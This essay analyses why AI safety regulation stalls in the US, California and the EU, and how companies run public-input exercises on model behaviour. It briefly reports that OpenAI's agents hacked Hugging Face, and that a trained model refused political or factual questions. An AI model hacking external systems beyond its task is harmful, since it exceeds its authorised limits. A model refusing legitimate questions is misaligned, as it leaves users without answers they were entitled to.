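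Obernolte and Trahan spent seven weeks revising the draft and introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. It won over some critics. The consumer group Public Knowledge endorsed it, according to a statement published by Capitol Releases, and another former critic called it the strongest AI safety proposal to date. Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic co-sponsor, called it "not perfect" but wanted a bill that could become law (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

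In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, ARI objected that the bill would override state laws immediately, while the private auditors meant to replace them would take years to set up. It also objected that the override had no expiry date, although Roll Call was still describing it as a three-year measure in September. Under the bill, companies would decide for themselves whether to release a high-risk model, though the government could halt deployment.

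In September, ARI (2026) and a broad coalition of other groups wrote to Senate leaders that a federal law should, at minimum, set binding government standards, require independent audits and leave states free to go further. Public Knowledge signed that letter, even though it also supports the FRONTIER Act, which would create a uniform national standard. A group's stated minimum is therefore a poor guide to whether it would prefer an actual bill to the status quo. Some of the disagreement in Congress may likewise be bargaining.

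Sanders and Casar have proposed a ban, which goes much further than a testing law, but that doesn't show they would vote to keep the voluntary scheme if testing were the only alternative. If they and other supporters of strict rules would accept testing, the wide range of proposals is less of an obstacle to passing a testing law than it looks.

The SAFE AI Act is meant to avoid the dispute over state laws. Under the outline its sponsors released on 19 November, federal rules would be "a floor – not a ceiling", as Jacobs put it in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). Maloy, a Republican from Utah, praised the outline for letting her state set its own safeguards. This should answer the objection that united ARI, the unions and many Democrats, but it gives up the single national standard that many Republicans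 and companies want in return for accepting federal rules.

### The veto and the voluntary accord

Even a united Congress would have had to deal with Trump, who in September called the AI safety issue a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. On 29 September, he and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI). According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX then agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, with minimum standards for internal controls due by 31 January 2027.

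The accord may make a strong law less likely, even if it also makes AI safer. In the earlier example of Krehbiel's model, Congress could raise a very lax rule to 6 despite a veto, but it could raise a rule at 3 only to 5. If the accord has already moved practice to 3, it can therefore prevent the larger improvement to 6. But a company can leave a voluntary accord, so a sceptical member of Congress might value it at much less than 3, which would make this effect smaller.

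Democrats won both chambers in November. When they take control in January, the unfinished bills will have lapsed, and their sponsors will have to start again. Cantwell could return as chair of the Senate Commerce Committee. She took no part in negotiating the Thune draft, and she has opposed both a light-touch approach and any override of state laws in exchange for weak federal rules. In the House, Ted Lieu, a leader of the Democrats' AI commission, promised in June to finish a framework by the end of the year. He and the Republican Nathaniel Moran also have a bill that would require a "kill switch" in powerful models (Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026).

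The lawmakers who newly control the agenda can bring these bills to a vote, but Trump can still veto them. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, argues that the threat of a veto favours light regulation that addresses the main concerns. In September, Basu predicted that federal agreement would be almost unimaginable until early 2029, whoever won the elections. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thinks a federal standard is possible.

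The dispute over state laws could make a veto harder to avoid. Trump wants to override those laws, so he has some reason to sign a bill that combines an override with federal safety rules. Democratic leaders are more likely to propose rules without an override, which would unite more of their own side but give him no such reason to sign. A bill that House leaders would have kept off the floor in 2026 may therefore reach the president in 2027 and be vetoed. Cantwell's aide has said her framework could become more than one bill. Separate bills would let popular measures pass on their own but make it harder to trade one measure for another.

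### What California dropped to get a law

In August 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, state senator Scott Wiener's AI safety bill on models that take enormous computing power to train. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September. A year later, he signed Wiener's narrower SB 53.

| Provision | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (enacted 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Written safety plan | Yes | Yes |
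| Reports of serious safety incidents | Yes | Yes |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | Yes |
| Ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Yes | No |
| Ability to shut a model down completely | Yes | No |
| Yearly outside audits | Yes, from 2026 | No |

SB 1047 had a majority among legislators, but Newsom vetoed it. Fewer than 50 of the 80 members of the State Assembly had voted for the bill, and an override would have needed 54. Wiener therefore had to persuade either several more members or the governor, and he wrote a narrower version to win over the governor.

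Newsom had objected that SB 1047 singled out the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. But SB 53 also covers only models above a very high computing threshold, and its strictest duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. His stated objection therefore cannot fully explain why he changed his mind, and SB 53's lighter duties probably mattered more. Newsom had also asked a group of experts for advice after the veto, and Wiener drew on their report, which made the new bill easier for Newsom to accept.

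Some companies also changed their positions. Anthropic said in 2024 that the benefits of SB 1047 probably outweighed its costs but did not endorse it, and later endorsed SB 53. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, asked California to treat companies as complying with its rules if they followed comparable federal or European ones.

Failing to pass a state law had also become worse for anyone who wanted oversight. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an executive order by President Biden still required developers to report safety tests of the most powerful models to the federal government. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which may explain part of the new agreement. The bill's text also became narrower that year, so the comparison cannot separate the two effects.

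California's compromise does not seem to have reduced the pressure for stronger rules, as compromises can. In November 2026, the state published recommendations that included state-set baseline safety standards, according to the Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*. Those standards would restore some of the compulsion that Wiener had dropped.

### How division protected state AI laws

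Opponents of state AI laws have been trying to get Congress to override them since 2025. Their failure shows how regulation can survive when its opponents disagree about what should replace it. Suppose 35 of 100 senators want to override state laws without adding federal rules, 25 would override them only in return for strong federal rules, and 40 want to keep them. Sixty senators would then accept some kind of override. A bill that only overrides state laws would get 35 votes. A bill that also adds strong federal rules would get 60, just enough to end a filibuster, but only if all 35 senators in the first group accept those rules. If even one of them would rather keep the state laws, the laws survive, although only 40 senators wanted to keep them at the outset.

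The first attempt to suspend state AI laws used a procedure that avoids the filibuster. In May 2025, the House voted 215 to 214 to pass a large budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on enforcing those laws. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who voted for the bill, later said she had not known about the moratorium and would have voted no if she had, which would have defeated the bill. Putting the moratorium in a bill about taxes and spending got it further than it might have gone alone, which fits the theory that an agenda setter gains by bundling issues.

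Budget bills need only a simple majority in the Senate, where Republicans held 53 seats. Cruz tied the moratorium to federal money for broadband, then negotiated a five-year version with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who wanted to protect children and musicians. Blackburn soon abandoned the compromise, arguing that Congress should not block state protections until it had passed federal ones. This position puts her in the group of 25 in the example. On 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

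The 99 votes to remove the moratorium greatly overstate how many senators wanted to leave AI to the states. Cruz had spent weeks promoting the measure, but he voted to remove it because by then it had no chance. Supporters of a moratorium could not agree on a version that even 50 senators would accept, so the filibuster was not the obstacle.

Republican leaders tried again to override state AI laws in November 2025, when they considered adding an override to the annual defence bill (Quinlan, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, 2025). Congress left it out. In December, Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening to withhold some broadband money from states that had them. The privacy group EPIC has contested every federal attempt since then, arguing that no president or agency can erase a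 state's law (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). Trump's order could discourage states from enforcing their laws, but only Congress or a court could set those laws aside.

Obernolte and Trahan's June draft was the first of these efforts to offer substantial federal rules in exchange for overriding state laws. In Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, they acknowledged that California, New York and Illinois had done serious work, but argued that the risks of AI cross state lines. A document from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) listed a California law on disclosing training data among those the draft would override. Lawyers at DLA Piper thought the draft could also override the three state laws aimed at frontier developers (*Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026).

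People who wanted strong regulation thought the draft's federal rules were too weak to justify overriding state laws, while some supporters of an override did not want the federal rules. Division among lawmakers has helped keep state laws in force, as has the defense of those laws by governors and attorneys general of both parties. But Republicans controlled both chambers and the presidency in 2025, and could have passed the moratorium that year if they had been united.

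Whether leaving AI regulation to the states is good depends on the laws they pass. Companies must follow rules that differ from state to state, and a weak law may give people false confidence. Supporters say state laws are the only binding rules American frontier developers face, and that a federal replacement could take years.

### Europe's deadline

If Congress can't agree on an AI bill, no new federal rules take effect. In the European Union, disagreement would have let new rules apply, because the AI Act had already scheduled them. The Act took effect in August 2024, but its duties start on different dates. Those for high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring or credit decisions, were due to apply from 2 August 2026 unless lawmakers changed the date.

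By late 2025, few people thought Europe was ready to apply its rules on high-risk AI. The technical standards for complying with them were late, and several countries had not yet chosen the authorities that would enforce them. On 19 November, the European Commission proposed delaying the rules until standards were available, but no later than December 2027 for most high-risk uses and August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery.

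The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, both had to approve any delay. Unlike the residents in Romer and Rosenthal's model, they could also amend the proposal. Both wanted fixed dates, so companies would not have to wait for the Commission to decide that the standards were ready. They disagreed about products already covered by their own safety laws. Parliament wanted to exempt more of them from the AI Act's direct requirements, and talks broke down over this on 28 April.

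Negotiators reached a deal nine days later. The duties for high-risk uses such as hiring would start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in products on 2 August 2028. The deal gave machinery the special treatment that Parliament had wanted for a longer list of products. It also banned AI systems that create sexual images of people without their consent or sexual images of children.

The deadline strengthened the position of anyone content with the original dates, because the duties would have taken effect if lawmakers failed to agree. Those who most wanted relief for manufacturers had the most to lose from further delay in the talks, and they settled for relief for machinery, as the setter model would predict. But the new ban was probably not a concession made in exchange for delaying the duties, since both Parliament and the Council had already supported it.

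Negotiators agreed on the delay in less than six months, compared with more than two and a half years for the original act. The deadline explains only part of that speed, because changing dates is much simpler than writing a new law. Nearly everyone involved also expected confusion if the duties applied before the standards existed, so letting them take effect on schedule was unattractive even to people who supported them. If they had thought the rules were ready, disagreement over machinery could have blocked the delay and let the rules take effect on time.

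## Is disagreement among critics the cause?

Republicans failed to override state AI laws in 2025 largely because they could not agree on a replacement. But a policy with divided critics might survive even if those critics agreed, because of any of company lobbying, competition, the critics' lack of formal power or a decision-maker's honest support for the policy.

### What each explanation predicts

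Suppose critics agreed on a replacement and nothing else changed. Or suppose they stayed divided, but each group could veto keeping the current policy. For example, a company might need every group's consent each year to keep releasing models under its present rules. A veto over changes would be a less useful case because it would only protect the policy further.

| Why the policy survives | If critics agreed on a replacement | If they stayed divided but could veto the policy's renewal |
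|---|---|---|
| Critics are divided | It changes | It lapses if any group prefers the default, but critics still can't agree on a replacement |
| Companies use money and influence | Little changes, or companies weaken the replacement | Companies lobby the groups that hold the veto |
| Companies and countries compete | Companies carry on unless the replacement also binds their rivals | Companies subject to the veto slow down and others may overtake them |
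| Critics have no formal route | Nothing changes | Critics win concessions despite their differences |
| Decision-makers support the policy or are unsure | It changes only if the agreement persuades them | They make concessions to keep as much of it as they can |

Only the first explanation implies that agreement among critics would be enough to change a policy, but several explanations may be true of the same policy. If critics are both divided and powerless, agreement alone will achieve nothing. If they gain the power to make proposals while still divided, they may waste it by backing rival ones. So when a policy survives an agreement among its critics, division was not the only obstacle, though it may have been one of them.

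### Company money and influence

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell et al., 2024) reports 17 interviews with AI policy experts from government, research and civil society, none of whom worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI models. In 15 interviews, the experts named agenda-setting as an important channel of industry influence. They meant shaping which problems and remedies officials think about, which is broader than deciding what comes to a vote. Direct advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners, came up in 13 interviews, influence over academic research in 10, and donations in only 4.

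Companies can set the agenda for regulation without openly opposing it. For example, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy gave officials a starting point for rules. Companies can also move a discussion into technical details, where they know far more than officials do. One former congressional staffer compared this to arguing with the military about its own statistics. Industry had also hired 85% of the lobbyists who worked on AI in Washington in 2023.

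Most of the experts were worried about this influence but did not think companies had already captured American AI policy. The experts also disagreed about what regulation in the public interest should achieve, naming 14 goals. Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews, and no other goal in more than seven. The sample was small and not random, and the interviews took place in early 2024, before most of the events described here.

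In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) found 249 instances of 27 tactics of industry influence, from lobbying to playing down risks, in 100 news articles. The count depends heavily on judgement, because the two readers of each article at first chose exactly the same tactics for only 21 of the 100. A quarter of the articles also came from a collection that experts had compiled on such tactics. Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs. One of them, Zeerak Talat, said in Holyrood's *AI companies adopting playbook of big tobacco and big pharma* that the team could not draw a causal link between companies' attempts at capture and citizens' loss of influence.

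Both studies are good evidence that companies try to shape policy in many ways, but neither shows what policy would have been without those efforts. The clearest sign of an effect is the June 2026 executive order, in which lobbying reportedly cut the requested review period from 90 days to 30. However, the large study of Washington lobbying around 2000 found that differences in resources explained less than 5% of the variation in success. That study covered ordinary disputes, and companies may have more influence over a technology that few officials understand.

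### Competition between companies and countries

In a *prisoner's dilemma*, each side does better by refusing to cooperate, although both would be better off if they both cooperated. Suppose two AI companies must each choose to slow down or race. If both slow down, each gets a payoff of 3, and if both race, each gets 2. If only one slows down, it gets 1 and its rival gets 4. Racing gives a higher payoff whatever the other company does (4 instead of 3, or 2 instead of 1), so both race and end up with 2. Their managers could agree completely about the danger and still make the same choice.

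Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies the prisoner's dilemma to the leading companies and to the contest with China. Dasdan (2026), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, adds that the problem lasts only if agreements are hard to enforce. He compares AI with past arms control on eight dimensions and finds AI less favourable on most. The ratings are his own, and he applies the model only if racing is the better choice whatever others do. If a company would rather slow down when it expects its rivals to, it needs only a credible assurance that they will.

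More than a thousand AI company employees described this pressure in a public letter in July 2026, and they are well placed to know. Companies also have a motive to stress it, since it gives them an excuse to carry on. Anthropic's six-week training delay is too short to test whether they are right.

Competition explains the overall pace of AI development better than it explains the absence of particular laws. A compulsory testing law would bind every American developer, so their rivalry with each other gives them little reason to oppose it. Fear of losing to China gives them a reason, but only to the extent that testing would slow them down. If competition is the main obstacle, agreement among American critics will not remove it unless they agree on a rule that Chinese companies would also have to obey.

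### No formal route for critics

A dispute in August 2026 nearly tested what happens when critics agree but have no power to decide. On 4 August, the Trump administration told a handful of companies that it would not publish its framework for the voluntary reviews in its June order, according to Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026). People in the industry worried that other companies would not take part because they knew too little about the framework.

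Later that month, senators asked the administration to work with Congress to put a public framework into law, and to provide an unclassified account of current policy within 30 days (Office of Senator Gillibrand, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026). On 9 September, a coalition asked Trump to release the existing White House AI framework (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

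These critics disagreed on other matters, but they all wanted more openness. The coalition's demand was simple: it wanted the release of a document that already existed, so nobody had to negotiate the contents. Yet five weeks after the refusal, the coalition was still asking, as we would expect if the critics' lack of power was the obstacle. The administration may also have thought secrecy was right, since it was using a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models to review.

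ChatGPT users had no formal power over OpenAI either, yet the company brought back GPT-4o a year earlier after they objected. They could cancel their subscriptions, which gave OpenAI a reason to listen that the White House lacked.

### Uncertainty and sincere support

Some people think a central AI regulator would do harm even if every critic agreed on how to design it. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that schools, hospitals, lawyers, media companies and others whose interests AI threatens would put pressure on such a regulator, and could use it to slow useful products. The argument doesn't depend on AI companies wanting rules that keep out competitors, which the paper says large technology companies have seldom sought. A legislator who accepts the argument has a reason to prefer the voluntary scheme, regardless of donations or whether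 critics agree.

Some officials don't know what to do. Broad agreement among independent experts should sway them, because it is evidence about which policy would work, but it should not sway officials who are only following donors.

Uncertainty can increase industry influence. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points out that policymakers who know they lack expertise seek it from others, and that the dominant companies supplying it have their own interests. Money can also amplify sincere opinions. One expert interviewed by Wei and colleagues said that companies can support people who already share their views, without having to change anyone's mind. An official may then hear a sincere argument many times because a company paid for the conference.

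### The statement on superintelligence

Critics have tried several times to overcome their differences by agreeing on one short statement. One of these, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until there is "strong public buy-in". The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, launched the statement on 22 October 2025, as Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported. It has since collected more than 71,000 signatures.

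The signers had little else in common. They included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, evangelical leaders and an adviser to the Pope (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*).

They could all sign because the statement does not specify who would enforce the prohibition, what research would have to stop, how to measure public buy-in or what to do about countries that refused to join. People also understood the word "prohibition" differently. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures.

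Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, objected to this vagueness. According to *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence*, he argued that any workable version "would not feel nice to sign", because stopping every developer would take a global body with dangerous powers. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied that people were right to call for a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that child labour laws are much easier to put into practice.

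Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, assumed that the conditions for lifting the prohibition were meant to win over people like Ball. But Ball said the conditions were what worried him, because he could not see how existing research could continue under them. He would have stayed silent if the statement had said never to build superintelligence. So a clause that looks like a compromise can lose support as well as gain it.

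Alongside the statement, the institute published a poll in which 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Only 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. Tegmark concluded that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. That doesn't follow, because some of the other 95% may have had no opinion.

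More than a year later, there is no such prohibition. Sanders and Casar have proposed one in Congress, but not all of the statement's supporters have backed it. Representative Don Beyer, who also signed, sponsors the SAFE AI Act, which would require safety frameworks and incident reports. He may support both, but no one could have known from his signature alone which law he would write.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

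In a more recent attempt, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a letter on 28 July 2026, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Others soon added their names. The signers included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer.

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It did not ask anyone to use the tools yet, and it did not say what they were, who would decide to use them, how long a slowdown might last or whether it would apply to open weights. The last omission was convenient because the industry had been arguing about open models only days before.

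The signers' views differed. Peter Wildeford, of the AI Policy Network, told Nolan that many of the signers he had spoken to did not want a pause. The OpenAI researcher Leo Gao wrote in a comment published with the letter that "we must coordinate to slow down the race". John Schulman, of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved. Zvi Mowshowitz strongly endorsed the request in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, but would have gone somewhat further.

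Axios reported that Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the letter's language. The letter is therefore a poor example of outside critics uniting against the companies. It was partly an agreement among the people who run the companies, so its signers needed a formal route less than most critics do. They could have slowed their own companies down, but they said no company could risk doing so alone.

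After the letter, the debate changed more than the law did. Two months later, the White House accord offered voluntary measures for companies. Chatbot subscribers sued four companies over their leaders' public support for a slowdown. In November, Amodei proposed a detailed law, and people who could easily have agreed with the letter now had specific terms to object to. Lifland thought the plan was too weak, and Sacks thought it would benefit Anthropic. There is no good evidence that the letter caused any of these events. A week before the letter, OpenAI had revealed that its AI agents had hacked Hugging Face, which would have increased the pressure for action anyway.

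The signers of each document agreed on a direction, but a legislator needs a bill, so neither document shows that agreement doesn't work. In the earlier example of licences and audits, all 70 people who wanted an outside check could have signed a statement saying so, and they would still have split in a vote on audits. A fair test would be a statement in which groups with different aims named one bill they all preferred to the status quo.

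### Does anyone divide critics on purpose?

If division protects a policy, the policy's defenders might try to create division. *Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) gives a theoretical reason why a powerful group might want a divided public. In the model, a single "elite" needs majority support for whichever of two policies it wants. The elite can change public opinion, but large shifts take disproportionately more resources than small ones, and the elite does not know which policy it will want next.

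Suppose 80% of the public supports policy A. The elite wants A this year but is equally likely to want A or B next year. Getting its way is worth 10 each year. Moving opinion by 10 percentage points costs 1, moving it by 20 points costs 4, and moving it by 30 points costs 9.

If the elite leaves opinion alone and later wants B, it will have to spend 9 to move opinion by thirty points to an even split, where it can choose either policy. There is an even chance that it will want B, so the expected cost is 4.5. If it instead spends 1 now to reduce support for A from 80% to 70%, it still gets A this year, and a later switch will cost only 4. The expected total is 1 plus half of 4, or 3. The elite therefore gains by eroding support for a policy it currently likes.

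Kunievsky proves that over a long period, such an elite never moves opinion away from an even split and may move it closer to one. The elite moves opinion faster when persuasion becomes cheaper, as he expects it to with AI.

The result can reverse when two elites with opposite aims take turns in power, because winning over an evenly divided public costs the rival little. With the costs above, the rival would pay to move opinion by up to about 32 points, which costs about 10. The elite in power may therefore try to build support of more than 82%, which the rival could not profitably undo the following year. If persuasion costs little enough, however, the rival can profitably undo any majority, and both elites push opinion back towards an even split.

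Kunievsky's model gives no firm prediction about AI policy because several groups compete over it. The model also concerns a different kind of division, in which an elite wants opinion evenly split between two policies so that it can change policy with little effort. In most of the AI disputes, critics want several different replacements, and the question is why policy doesn't change. The model comes closest to these disputes when a majority opposes a policy that an elite wants to keep. The elite then only needs to move opinion to an even split. But an AI company's managers don't need majority support to keep their own rules, so they have less reason to try to shift opinion.

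Kunievsky's prediction about AI also depends on persuasion being cheap, which others doubt. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) predicts that lasting changes in public opinion will remain hard to achieve even with widespread use of AI. AI persuasion can also reduce polarization. Walter's *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (2025) found that chatbots did so in two randomised trials with representative American samples.

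An opponent of regulation might not need to divide the public. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* reports an experiment in several countries that exposed people to competing political narratives about AI and jobs. The narratives changed people's policy preferences in the expected directions but made them less likely to take political action.

None of this is evidence that anyone has deliberately divided the critics of an AI policy. Birhane and colleagues' list of 27 tactics does not include this one. The closest is organising small companies to oppose a policy, which adds new opponents without splitting the existing supporters. The omission is only weak evidence that critics are never deliberately divided, because the list was based largely on published reports and anyone using this tactic would try to keep it quiet. In early 2026, employees of Google and OpenAI accused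 the Department of War of trying to divide AI companies, but those companies were defending limits on the use of their models.

Ordinary bargaining can also divide critics unintentionally. A company that asks for an exemption for open models may win over critics who care about open weights and weaken the rest. To show that the company meant to divide them, we would need internal documents or testimony about its motive.

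### Which AI cases does disagreement explain?

| Case | Best-supported explanation | Role of disagreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| State AI laws survived the 2025 moratorium | Supporters of an override wanted different federal rules | Main cause | Fairly high |
| Congress passed no frontier safety law | House leaders' control of the agenda, Trump's opposition and disputes over state laws | Contributing cause | Moderate |
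| Government review stayed voluntary | Trump's own choice, after lobbying | Minor | Moderate |
| American companies may still publish weights | Support from powerful companies | Minor | Moderate |
| Companies control their own safety frameworks | Critics have no vote | Minor | High |
| AI development continues at its present pace | Competition between companies and with China | Possibly contributing | Low |
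| Geneva talks produced no treaty mandate | Russia's veto | Minor | High |

The moratorium is the case that best supports disagreement as the cause, because under most rival explanations it would have passed. Many companies wanted a single national standard, and competition with China was an argument for one. Neither a veto nor a filibuster stood in the way, and Blackburn said she abandoned the compromise because federal protections were lacking. Some senators may have thought that states should regulate AI, so disagreement over federal rules was probably not the whole explanation.

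Whether disagreement explains the missing federal safety law is harder to judge. If supporters had united behind one bill, they might have forced a vote in the House, but they would still have had to get past a filibuster and Trump's veto. Agreement was therefore probably necessary to pass a law in 2026, but not sufficient.

From January, Democratic leaders can schedule a vote themselves, which removes one rival explanation. If a bill then fails because its supporters cannot settle the dispute over state laws, the case that disagreement is the cause will be much stronger. If a bill passes and Trump vetoes it, the veto will be the better explanation.

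## Who sets the agenda when the public is consulted on AI behaviour?

Most people who dislike an AI company's rules have no formal way to change them. Since 2023, however, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have each run *collective-input exercises*, which are structured attempts to let members of the public shape how an AI system behaves. These can give outsiders some influence, but the company still decides what to ask and what to do with the answers.

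The table compares the main exercises. In every one, the company was free to ignore the results.

| Exercise | Who chose the topic? | Who could add options? | How did organisers combine the answers? | What applied if participants disagreed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | Anthropic and a nonprofit partner | Participants, subject to moderation | They kept statements with high support in every opinion group | Anthropic's other training |
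| OpenAI's grants, 2023–24 | OpenAI set the broad question and ten teams chose the details | It varied by team | It varied by team | OpenAI's existing rules |
| OpenAI's survey, 2025 | OpenAI | Participants could write criteria, but nobody else voted on them | Researchers and an AI model looked for shared preferences | OpenAI's existing rules |
| Meta's forums on generative AI, 2023 and 2024 | Meta | Only the organisers | They measured support for each proposal before and after discussion | Meta's own decision |
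| Meta's forum on AI glasses, held in 2025 and published in 2026 | Meta | Only the organisers | They measured support for each proposal before and after discussion | Meta's own decision |

### How Polis finds points of agreement

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on a *constitution*, a written list of principles. In 2023, the company and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 American adults to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" (Anthropic, *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process*, 2023). Huang, Liao and colleagues turned the answers into a second constitution and trained a model on it (*Collective Constitutional AI*, 2024).

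Participants used Polis, an open-source website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements. The organisers wrote the first 21 statements, seven of them based on Anthropic's existing constitution. After casting 30 votes, participants could add their own. They submitted 1,127, and moderators cut the list to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense, insults and anything they considered irrelevant.

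One of the statements the moderators removed as irrelevant was "The AI should report illegal activity". A chatbot in 2023 could not report anyone, so removing it was reasonable. But an AI agent that can send email could, and people might well disagree about whether it should. A moderator judging what is technically possible can therefore settle a question of values before anyone votes on it.

Polis sorts people who tend to vote alike into opinion groups. In this exercise it found two, one nearly twice as large as the other. For each statement, the researchers estimated the share of each group that agreed, then multiplied the shares together. They call the result *group-aware consensus*:

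score = (share of group A that agrees) × (share of group B that agrees)

The size of the groups does not affect the score. If everyone in the larger group and 60% of the smaller one agree with a statement, it scores only 0.60, although about 86% of all participants support it.

The researchers kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's constitution, which set the cut-off at 0.723. A statement with equal support in both groups needed slightly more than 85% of each to pass. The median score was 0.70, so at least half of the 275 statements failed. If Polis had found five groups instead of two, a statement with 90% support in every group would have scored 0.59 and failed.

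The smaller opinion group could block any statement it disliked, so the process was only partly the kind of majority rule that *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a law paper, describes. People who don't form a group of their own have less protection. If 5% of each group object to a statement and everyone else agrees, it still scores 0.90.

Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same. The two constitutions shared about half of their concepts, but the public's version gave more weight to objectivity and to accessibility for people with disabilities. The models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and human raters found little difference in how helpful or harmless they were. The public's model showed less bias on all nine social dimensions tested.

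When asked whether the Moon landing was faked, the public's model explained why scientists think it was real, while the other model refused to answer. But the public's model seems to have refused more often when asked for political opinions. Its answers were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of every American political group, from very conservative to very liberal, than the other model's, and the researchers think the refusals explain this. People who disagree about politics can all support a principle of impartiality, but a model may satisfy it by avoiding politics.

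These differences suggest that public input can change a model's behaviour, although the tests did not directly measure how well either model followed its constitution. According to its 2024 model card for Claude 3, Anthropic also used one result of this research in that product, adding a principle on disability rights.

The public's constitution did not replace Anthropic's. Anthropic's current constitution, *Claude’s Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), describes "Anthropic’s intentions for Claude’s values and behavior". Its credited authors are Anthropic staff, several Claude models and other contributors.

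### A program that drafts group statements

Polis can only select statements that somebody has already written, whereas Google DeepMind's "Habermas machine", a program named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, writes new ones. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested it with small groups in the United Kingdom that discussed social and political questions (*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, 2024).

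Each member first writes an opinion on the question. A language model drafts several statements that might express the group's common ground, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them. The program combines the predicted rankings using a voting method that always selects a Condorcet winner (a draft that beats every other in head-to-head comparisons) if there is one. Members then criticise the winning draft, and the program uses their criticisms to write revised drafts.

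The experiments involved 5,734 people. Participants preferred the program's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and rated them clearer, more informative and less biased. The human mediators were not professionals, so the result does not show that the program would outperform a skilled one. Agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points after deliberation. The revised statements gave weight to dissenters' criticisms while following the majority's position. Tessler and colleagues obtained similar results in a virtual citizens' assembly with a representative British sample.

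The program has no way to check facts, and participants communicated with one another only through it. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026), which Bakker co-wrote, says it also takes up a lot of each person's time and proposes that AI agents deliberate on people's behalf. This would save time, but participants would have to trust their agents to represent them accurately, including on questions they had never considered.

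The Habermas machine can find a compromise that no participant thought of, which could help critics who agree on the direction of a change but not its details. But the researchers chose the questions. If an AI company used the program to ask how its chatbot should refuse requests for political speeches, a group could produce a good statement on how to refuse politely without discussing whether the chatbot should refuse at all.

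### OpenAI's grants and survey

OpenAI at first paid others to design public consultations. In May 2023, its nonprofit offered ten grants of $100,000 each for experiments in democratically deciding what rules AI should follow, "within the bounds defined by the law" (OpenAI, *Democratic inputs to AI*, 2023). Nearly 1,000 teams applied (OpenAI, *Democratic inputs to AI grant program*, 2024).

Rappler reported that 85% of one team's participants supported a clause that the chosen policy should be "expanded on and updated regularly as new issues arise". Such broad support is unsurprising because the clause doesn't specify what the policy should contain.

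The Meaning Alignment Institute deliberately chose harder subjects. In its *OpenAI x DFT*, 500 Americans considered questions such as how a chatbot should respond to someone asking for advice about abortion. The institute tried to identify the values participants considered wisest, and reported that the process helped bridge their differences. It was assessing its own method, but the trial at least shows that a consultation doesn't have to avoid divisive topics.

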